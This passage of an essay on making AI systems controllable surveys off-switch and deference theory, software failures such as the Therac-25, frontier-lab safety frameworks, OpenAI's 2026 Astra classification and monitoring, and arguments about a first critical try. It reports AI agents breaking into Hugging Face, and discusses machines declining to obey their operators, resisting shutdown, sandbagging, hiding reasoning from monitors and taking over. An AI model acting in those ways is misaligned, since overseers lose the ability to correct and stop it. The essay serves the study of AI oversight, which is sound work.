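Some researchers think that a machine which stops deferring at 95% is behaving correctly. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that a machine which uses people's orders to infer what they want can do better than one that always obeys, unless the people are perfectly rational. In their simulations, the machine became less obedient as it learned, until it followed an order only when that was the best choice. They suggest that a self-driving car should defer to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

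The result depends on the machine having an accurate model of the person. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the things the simulated person cared about, the machine obeyed less than it should have, and the person could end up worse off than with a machine that always followed orders. Including irrelevant considerations did much less harm and made the machine more obedient. They proposed a probation period in which the machine obeys every order while checking whether its own model would have led it to the same choice. If its choices would often have differed from the orders, the model is probably missing something and the machine should keep obeying. They concluded that designers should err on the side of obedience for now and aim for selective obedience in the long run. On this view, the requirement to obey would loosen rather than tighten as machines improved.

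Better human judgement would help, but Garber and colleagues showed that a machine may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human when each knows something the other doesn't. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code is for. Running code that matches the system has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of -5, and old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of -1.

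If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks her only about modern code, they average 1.75. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, made the assistant defer less.

The difficulty goes away if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, because the human can then make the decision alone with no worse result. Passing on one fact about a piece of code is easy. A system that has read a million documents would need to give the human a very good summary, and the human would need a way to check it.

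### When the machine itself is faulty

Ryan Carey (2017) raised a more practical objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (CIRL is an older name for assistance games). People want an off switch mainly in case the programmers have made a mistake, and that is when deference through uncertainty can fail. In Carey's example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a bold one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function that makes it score the loss of 50 as a gain of 54, so it takes the bold action whatever the human says.

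The disaster happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than a working machine could ever gain. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. If engineers hard-wire the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action, switch off any machine that disobeys, and gain 0.9 on average. But the loss returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

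The probation period catches only some of these faults. Carey describes a machine that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It predicts the human perfectly, passes its probation and then always does the bad one. He argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module.

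*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) covers a debate about whether conditional deference is desirable or a flaw. Carey's side seems more important for anyone building a system, because Milli and colleagues describe what a machine with a good model should do, and a builder can't assume the machine's model is good.

Later theory has moved towards putting safety above the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across the class of problems it covers, no single reward summed over time can meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction. It proposes separate objectives in strict order of priority, with the safety objectives ranked above the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) rederives the original off-switch results using real machine-learning models that learn preferences. It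 also drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options.

Russell still wants machines that are never fully certain of their goals, but he also wants an off switch that works without their cooperation. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, he says a universal off switch for AI agents would be technically difficult but is necessary. The switch, which sounds a lot like Carey's module, would need a cryptographic shutdown code that an agent could not break, disable or leave out when copying itself.

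All these results concern idealised machines, and companies don't build today's language models by solving assistance games. Still, how a language model responds to correction also depends on how its designers set up its objective and its uncertainty, and they make those choices early.

### Simple machines with a lot of authority

Another argument for early safety doesn't depend on a theory of goals, because very simple software has already killed people. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) recounts that its designers removed the hardware interlocks, which physically block a dangerous beam, and relied on the computer to detect a dangerous set-up. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines, of which there were only 11,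 gave six known massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, a set of lecture slides by Feitelson, traces the overdoses to race conditions, faults that appear only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed. An operator who corrected a prescription quickly enough could leave the machine set partly for one treatment and partly for another. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but it still had the interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked, and they blew a fuse instead of letting the beam through. Because both machines had the fault, comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the interlocks.

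AECL tried to add safety to the Therac-25 after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. It modified the machines in September 1985 and claimed to have made them at least 100,000 times safer, but a modified machine injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, that December, Leveson and Turner report. They also caution that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation nobody thought of, rather than coding errors. This supports considering safety early, because engineers write the requirements first. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls even the remaining hardware backups.

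In 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost over $460 million because of a software fault that its staff could not find in time. On 1 August, the firm had new code on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting reactivated a function that the firm had abandoned in 2003. The function should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but programmers had moved the code that tracked how much had been filled and never retested the function. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

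Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed those emails as alerts. When engineers intervened, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the problem to all eight. They were able to stop the system but had no prepared way to tell what to shut down.

The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. False readings led to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far the software could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and the software could activate again after the pilots corrected it.

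Boeing had classed a false activation in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise it and respond. The FAA's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe therefore did not rule out the design. In terms of the earlier calculation, Boeing gave the system four times as much authority and overestimated the share of errors that people would catch. The redesigned system, which did not require more sophisticated software, compares both sensors, activates only once per event and never overpowers the pilots.

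Like the valve controller in the chemical plant, these systems had little capability but enough authority to do great harm. The cases are strong evidence against giving a system that authority first and adding safeguards later. They are weaker evidence about systems in general, because people remember them for going wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the simple controllers that ran for decades without trouble. People who favour waiting could also accept the lesson for systems with authority and still favour waiting for the rest.

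### The cost of adding safety late

Under the earlier formula, early safety work is worth doing when the chance that it will still apply to the later design is greater than 1/k, where k is the cost of doing the work later divided by the cost of doing it now. Software engineers have often estimated a very high k. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Barry Boehm and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, though closer to five times as much for small, non-critical systems. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004), Stecklein and colleagues at NASA gave a range from 29 to more than 1,500 times for errors found once a system is in operation.

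If k is 100, early work is worthwhile even if it has only a 1% chance of carrying over. But newer data cast doubt on such large values of k. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2017) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to fix problems later. Those projects all followed the same disciplined method, so k may be higher elsewhere.

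Soo Hoo and colleagues estimated in 2001 that security spending returned 21% at the design stage, 15% during implementation and 12% during testing. These figures favour starting early, but by much less than a factor of 100, and they came from a firm that sold security advice. Boeing's loss is also a poor guide to the cost of rewriting software late. In January 2020 the company put the cost of the 737 MAX grounding at more than $18 billion, but much of that came from compensating airlines and halting production.

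Fixing a bug also differs from making a system controllable. A bug is usually in one place, so an engineer who finds it can change a few lines. Controllability depends on the whole system, so studies of bug repair may be a poor guide to how much work it takes to add.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times better than models given safeguards only after training, and the filtering didn't harm their unrelated abilities. This result supports building safety in, but it is narrow. The models could still use dangerous information given in a prompt, and developers can filter out a body of knowledge much more easily than a tendency to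 resist correction.

### Equal progress on safety and capability

Developers who build in safety from the start still need to know how much is enough at each stage. In *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory argue that safety and capability should increase at the same pace, following the 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. They describe three layers of safety work. The first brings a model's behaviour roughly into line with human values. The second, which is the closest to controllability, lets people inspect the model's reasoning and intervene in it. The third has the system examine and correct itself.

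The laboratory put the idea into practice with *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a model that reasons about both text and images. The model was trained in stages, using automatic checkers that scored safety, values and knowledge. The laboratory reported an average improvement of about 47% over the original model on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general ability.

But the laboratory started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a finished model from Alibaba. By Russell's definition, it was making AI safe rather than making safe AI. Its success is evidence that safety training can achieve a lot late in the process. Those benchmarks mostly test how a model answers risky requests, so they provide little evidence about whether people could stop it if it were running as an agent.

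A 45-degree line also needs a scale on each axis, and safety has no agreed unit. Suppose a developer cuts a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.1% while doubling the length of task it can complete. Safety has improved tenfold as a ratio, well ahead of capability, but by only 0.9 percentage points, which looks like very little. The angle of the line therefore depends on the choice of measure. Even with agreed units, equal progress might be too little for a system that is also gaining authority.

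The proposal describes it as a guiding principle, and it makes sense as one for dividing staff and computing power. It can't yet serve as a safety requirement, because nobody could show that a developer had broken it.

### Proof in place of testing

A more demanding proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, 2024), avoids the problem of units by requiring a proof. It describes systems with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in any situation the world model covers, or that its chance of failing is below some bound.

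In the earlier pressure vessel example, the world model would be the equations relating heat, valve position and pressure. The specification would be that the pressure never exceeds a set limit, and the verifier would prove that the controller can't violate it. The proof would hold however clever the controller was and whatever it was trying to do. Russell would go further and have computer chips run only software that comes with a valid proof.

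It is much harder to see how to write the equations for an assistant that answers a firm's letters, because nobody has a mathematical model of how customers react or a definition of harm that covers everything a reply might lead to. A proof also covers only what its world model includes. An engineer could have proved that the 737 MAX software responded correctly to its sensor, but the proof would have been useless because the sensor was wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that the parts are difficult to build, and they rank weaker and stronger versions of each, so a developer could still offer a partial guarantee.

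Russell says that "safe" is too general a property to define. In his talk he proposed that developers instead prove that their systems won't cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. He told Sinha in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct* that even this is very difficult in practice, because nobody understands how these systems work.

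The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 crossed the second of those lines. Nobody can currently prove that a language model will never attempt such a break-in. Proving that a small piece of network software lets no traffic out of a sandbox is a far more ordinary engineering task, and the proof would have to cover only that software and the hardware it runs on.

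## The case for raising requirements in steps

Developers can't yet prove that a language model is safe, but they can decide in advance how much protection each level of capability calls for. Most leading AI companies have promised that if a model turns out to be capable of something dangerous, they will have certain safeguards in place before going further. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls these promises if-then commitments.

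Part of the appeal of conditional commitments is political, because people who disagree about whether AI will ever help an amateur build a weapon can still agree on what a company should do if its model can. A sceptic such as LeCun should expect the promise to place little burden on companies, because he doesn't think the condition will be met soon. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can support the same promise, because it would take effect next year if they are right.

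### How an if-then commitment works

The rule on biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the procedure. OpenAI names a harm, a terrorist attack with a known pathogen or chemical, and the capability that would make it much more likely, which is giving meaningful help to a "novice", someone with only basic technical training. Testers check for that capability during development and before release. If the model has it, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and misuse, and must withhold the model if the protection isn't good enough.

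A model's help counts only if it goes beyond what a novice could get from the tools of 2021. Fixing the date keeps the standard from slipping, because a company can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that last year's models were nearly as bad. OpenAI also defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An error that empties a plumbing firm's bank account falls far below that threshold, so commitments of this kind don't address everyday errors.

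METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found similar components in the three company policies it compared. All three had conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient, and tests designed to bring out everything a model could do. The tests need to be this thorough because a weak test could miss a capability that triggers a requirement, which would let the company avoid that requirement.

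Raising requirements in steps saves money on weak systems. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI was monitoring its models' activity with a system that increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by an estimated 20%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI required this monitoring for training and tests that involved tools, but only for models at least as capable as one called Sol.

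Raising requirements in steps also makes safety work less likely to go out of date. In the earlier formula, q was the chance that early work would still apply to the later design. A developer who starts when a threshold is near knows the design, so q is higher. But the developer has to finish the work before the model crosses the threshold, and one who starts late may have to stop training while its engineers catch up.

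### Three company frameworks

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, each with a set of safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons.

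Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies less on fixed pairs of thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports assessing the danger from its models and the measures against it, along with a roadmap of the safeguards it plans to build. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. These changes make the policy more flexible, but they also make it harder for an outsider to say that Anthropic has broken it.

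Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version came out in September 2025, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The levels cover weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and AI research. The company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching a level, and internal councils review the response. A model that reaches a level needs a safety case review before public launch. The third version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

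OpenAI's framework is the closest of the three to a simple staircase. It has two levels in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat with lab equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
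| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months |

The levels differ in when the safeguards are due. At High, OpenAI needs them before it releases the model, although it must already protect the model against theft during development. At Critical, it needs the safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. Withholding a model keeps customers from misusing it, but a model at the Critical level in the cyber column can break into well-defended systems, so it might break into OpenAI's own while still in development.

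The three areas are all abilities to do damage in the world. OpenAI lists the abilities most relevant to controllability separately, as "Research Categories". These include resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, working for long periods without direction and underperforming on tests. OpenAI studies them but sets no High or Critical level for them. Some add to OpenAI's duties only when a model is already High or Critical in something else. For example, if a model has strong hacking skills and can also work alone for long periods, OpenAI must produce a report on safeguards against misalignment.

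OpenAI's reason is that a tracked area must be measurable, and thinking about some of these risks was not yet mature. That is a fair reason for leaving out a number, but it means that people's ability to stop a model becomes a requirement mainly when the model is skilled at hacking or biology. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework deals with the problem more directly by covering misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

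One of Anthropic's threat models is closer to what the worked example about the fleet of agents suggests. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal it. This threshold depends partly on how much authority a system has, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a better one.

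### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cyber classification is the best test so far of how requirements that rise in steps work when a company moves through the steps quickly. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026. It presented this as a precaution, because it had no definite proof that the model had reached that level.

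Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. Under the framework, OpenAI should then halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard when it wrote the framework in April 2025.

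OpenAI halted part of the work and tightened its practices. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI posted on 18 August, attributed the tighter practices to the break-in at Hugging Face and the preliminary evidence about Astra. By then, Help Net Security reported, some Astra training and tests met the new standards and OpenAI had allowed them to run. A significant number of others remained paused, as did OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Meanwhile, OpenAI was isolating untrusted code, tightening network restrictions and removing standing privileges.

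The framework's wording leaves unclear whether OpenAI complied, which is a weakness in a rule for the most dangerous models. OpenAI can point out that in August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and that it restarted work as the safeguards for that work became ready. But a reader of the 2025 text would probably have expected all development of Astra to stop until OpenAI had published what a Critical standard was.

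OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification on 1 September. OpenAI said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI released the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable it had broadly deployed.

So the public would still get Astra after it reached the Critical threshold, but in a restricted version. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, and kept the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints.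 Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training, and a thief could run an unprotected one without any of the other restrictions.

OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to find and repair their own security weaknesses, at a time when attackers were using AI more. Training a model to be useless at finding software flaws involves the same trade-off. Giving vetted defenders separate access reduces the problem, although small businesses are unlikely to be included.

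The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in the requirements below the Critical level. It happened during an internal evaluation, before OpenAI had classed any model as Critical. For internal use before release, the High level mostly required protection against theft, plus safeguards against misalignment if that use was on a large scale. OpenAI later tested the production safeguards it used for released models and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the company already had adequate safeguards but did not apply them early enough to cover internal evaluations.

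OpenAI seems to have drawn the same conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. The new version is supposed to cover training and deployment together and account for the environment a model operates in.

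### How the safety argument changes

A safeguard that everyone accepted at one level of capability may be useless at the next, because the reason for believing the model was safe no longer holds. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues (2024) set out the order in which they expect developers' reasons to stop holding.

The earliest argument that a model is safe is that it is unable to do the harm in question. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release, but that this would soon change. Once a model can do the harm, the developer has to argue that restrictions outside the model, such as monitoring and limited access, would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. When the model is too capable for those restrictions to be dependable, the developer has to show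 that the model can be trusted to behave as intended even though it could do otherwise.

A simplified formula shows why the work moves from one argument to the next. For a single disaster over a year,

risk = c × m × f,

where c is the chance that the model is able to cause the disaster, m is the chance that an able model would attempt it, for its own reasons or a user's, and f is the chance that the restrictions would then fail. Suppose the developer will accept a risk of one in 10,000. While c is one in 1,000, m × f can be as high as one in ten, and fairly ordinary safeguards are enough. When the model can certainly do it, c is 1 and m × f has to fall to one in 10,000. With restrictions that fail one time in a hundred, the model may attempt the disaster only one time in a hundred.

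A further gain in capability leaves c unchanged, but it may make the restrictions easier to evade. If they then fail half the time, m has to fall to one in 5,000 to keep the risk constant. The developer's evidence about the model's behaviour therefore has to become 50 times stronger, and that evidence comes from tests that a capable model might recognise. Clymer and colleagues list kinds of evidence that could help, such as reasoning that people can read and tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. They also describe a later stage, in which people defer to AI advisers that have proved more trustworthy than human decision-makers.

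The formula understates the risk by treating m and f as independent, since a model that wants to cause harm would presumably wait until the restrictions were weak. Nobody can currently measure any of the three numbers to one part in 10,000, either. The formula still helps to explain why requirements have to change in kind as well as in strictness. When c reaches 1, tests of inability are of very little use, even if a developer has spent years perfecting them.

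### Safety cases for training

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to the decision to deploy a system. That timing makes sense for an aircraft, because an unfinished aircraft can't leave the hangar by itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended safety cases to development, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to build as well as to release.

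OpenAI adopted this approach in principle after the summer's incidents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability bring unpredicted behaviour.

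The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Developers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. They should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a rate that would block further progress. The automatic graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide what it was doing. Developers should also keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter.

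The rules on who decides whether a training run can proceed are more unusual. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must look for weaknesses in the safety case, estimate the risk independently, and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, any one of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a newly discovered weakness undermines the case, OpenAI has to be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

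Clymer and colleagues had recommended something like the dissent report two years earlier. They wanted regulators to read an opposing "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case, much as a court hears both parties. OpenAI's version differs in that the dissenter and the judges all work for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure the guidelines would be enough, but thought a company that fully carried them out would be far ahead of current practice.

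The September guidelines did not cover deployment, either inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, filled that gap. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it trains frontier models with no live internet access. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and system-level controls. Clymer and colleagues expected the move from outside restrictions to trust to happen over generations of models, but in OpenAI's scheme a single model goes through it between training and release.

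The scheme also includes a requirement that comes close to true controllability. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research task's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software that runs a model must get Control Room's permission before it produces a response, and a stopped task is refused permission. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too. This rule already applied to frontier research, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that the control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't have to build their own off switch or remember to connect it.

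This is much like the small shutdown module that Carey wanted, since it works whether or not the model cooperates. How much it helps depends on how quickly somebody decides to use it. The earlier fleet of agents took a million actions a day, or about 400 every 35 seconds. In August OpenAI gave its teams 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. The fleet would take almost 21,000 actions in that time. OpenAI has since let the monitoring model trigger a stop itself, which removes most of that delay for any misbehaviour the monitor detects.

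### Companies that set their own thresholds

One objection is that companies write these requirements for themselves. Under each of the three frameworks, the company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership can reject it, and a board committee oversees the result. By contrast, the seat-back screens on an aircraft have to meet a fire standard that the manufacturer didn't choose, and the FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft.

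The company can also change the rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are better than nothing, and it makes little sense to hold one company to a rule that no longer protects anyone. Still, if every company had such a clause, a single careless developer could lower the standard for all of them, because each would only have to stay slightly more protective than a rival.

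Revising a requirement can be justified. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 would have suited agents poorly in 2026, and most of OpenAI's changes after July made its requirements stricter. It is more worrying when a company rewrites a threshold just as one of its models reaches it, because then nobody can tell whether the company learned something or needed a looser threshold. An outside body that had to approve changes could tell which.

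Some outside checks now exist. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks a published promise can now be breaking the law, though it still decides most of what it promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to explain how its practices matched the Act and the EU's code of practice, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

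OpenAI has also given outside evaluators access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, while Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Evaluators with access to training data and monitoring records can notice when a company is fooling itself about safety. But they can't stop a release, and they depend on the company for continued access. California's attorney general, who has sued OpenAI over what he counts as 80 incidents of lost control, evidently doesn't think voluntary arrangements are enough.

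Independent graders have rated the frameworks poorly. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. The median company would have scored 52% if it had copied the best existing practice among the twelve on each criterion, so much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved scientific problems.

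The winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which grades companies' conduct as well as their documents, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of much more capable systems. Both gradings are older than Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's guidelines for training, and the Institute is not neutral, since it is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Even so, graders with different methods both found the companies weakest on what a careful regulator would ask about first.

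### Similar models under different rules

If companies write their own thresholds, they may treat the same capability differently. People often cite two models from April 2026. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which had exceptional hacking skills, to selected organisations that would use it for defence. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber abilities, to ordinary customers the same month. OpenAI classed it as High, the same level as GPT-5.3-Codex, and applied the safeguards that High requires before release.

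Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by choice. It stated in the model's system card that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require the restriction, and the policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks like the one in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI released its model widely while complying with its cyber rule, so the difference between the two releases does not show that Anthropic's framework was stricter.

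This is awkward for defenders of if-then commitments, because the written thresholds explain so little of what happened. A threshold is only a minimum, and a company can choose to be more careful, but customers and governments can't plan around that discretion. OpenAI's decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was also outside the capability thresholds, and a rule based only on what a model can do would have allowed its release. According to thezvi, who quotes reporting by Maxwell Zeff of the Wall Street Journal, the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on asking users for permission.

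Common thresholds would address the inconsistency, but not the missing tests of behaviour. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027, thezvi reports. Around the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, went further and proposed shared standards that would require every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). More cautious companies would then no longer be at a competitive disadvantage, since their rivals would have to take the same precautions.

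Altman and Brockman would base the conditions for passing the first of these levels on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if it became far more capable than people can understand. Under their proposal, developers might have to delay a well-behaved model with no unusual weapons capabilities because they couldn't follow its work well enough. They leave open who would enforce this and what role governments would have.

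## The case that success with weak systems proves too little

A developer that raises its safeguards in steps uses what it learns from each model to decide how to handle the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, think this is unreliable when it matters most, because a safety method may succeed on every system so far and then fail on the first one strong enough to resist correction. If they are right, neither waiting nor raising requirements in steps is safe, and building safety in from the start helps only if developers get it right without testing it on a system that strong.

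### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The list's central argument has four steps.

1. Developers tune their safety methods on systems that can't escape correction, since practising on one that could would be reckless.
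2. A much stronger system has new options, so it may behave differently under the same methods.
3. If it turns against people and is strong enough to win, nobody can repair the mistake.
4. The first attempt that matters therefore has to succeed without a full rehearsal.

Developers correct a model by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the model. They can do this for a rude email but not for a successful takeover, because they would no longer be in a position to correct the model. A model therefore has to learn not to seize control by training in situations where it couldn't actually do so. Similarly, a firm that has trusted its bookkeeper only with petty cash has little evidence of how he will handle the payroll account.

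Developers can stage an opportunity for an AI to take over in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this would be enough only if they foresaw every problem that will matter later, reproduced all of them early, and found solutions that still worked on the real problems. He expects training against a staged takeover to produce a patch that fails in a far more capable system.

He also doesn't think developers can stay with weak systems. He points out that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop a competitor from building something dangerous six months later. He expected five other developers to gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the leading one.

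The argument allows that alignment is possible. Yudkowsky guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He also doesn't ask for certainty, and would settle for a useful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thinks people lack the chance to fail and try again, which is how they learned most other kinds of engineering.

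In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between the period when engineers can test their methods, before an AI is able to kill everyone, and the period when those methods have to work, once it can. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't reach after launch. Probes still fail, even though engineers understand the physics of space far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model.

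### The sharp left turn

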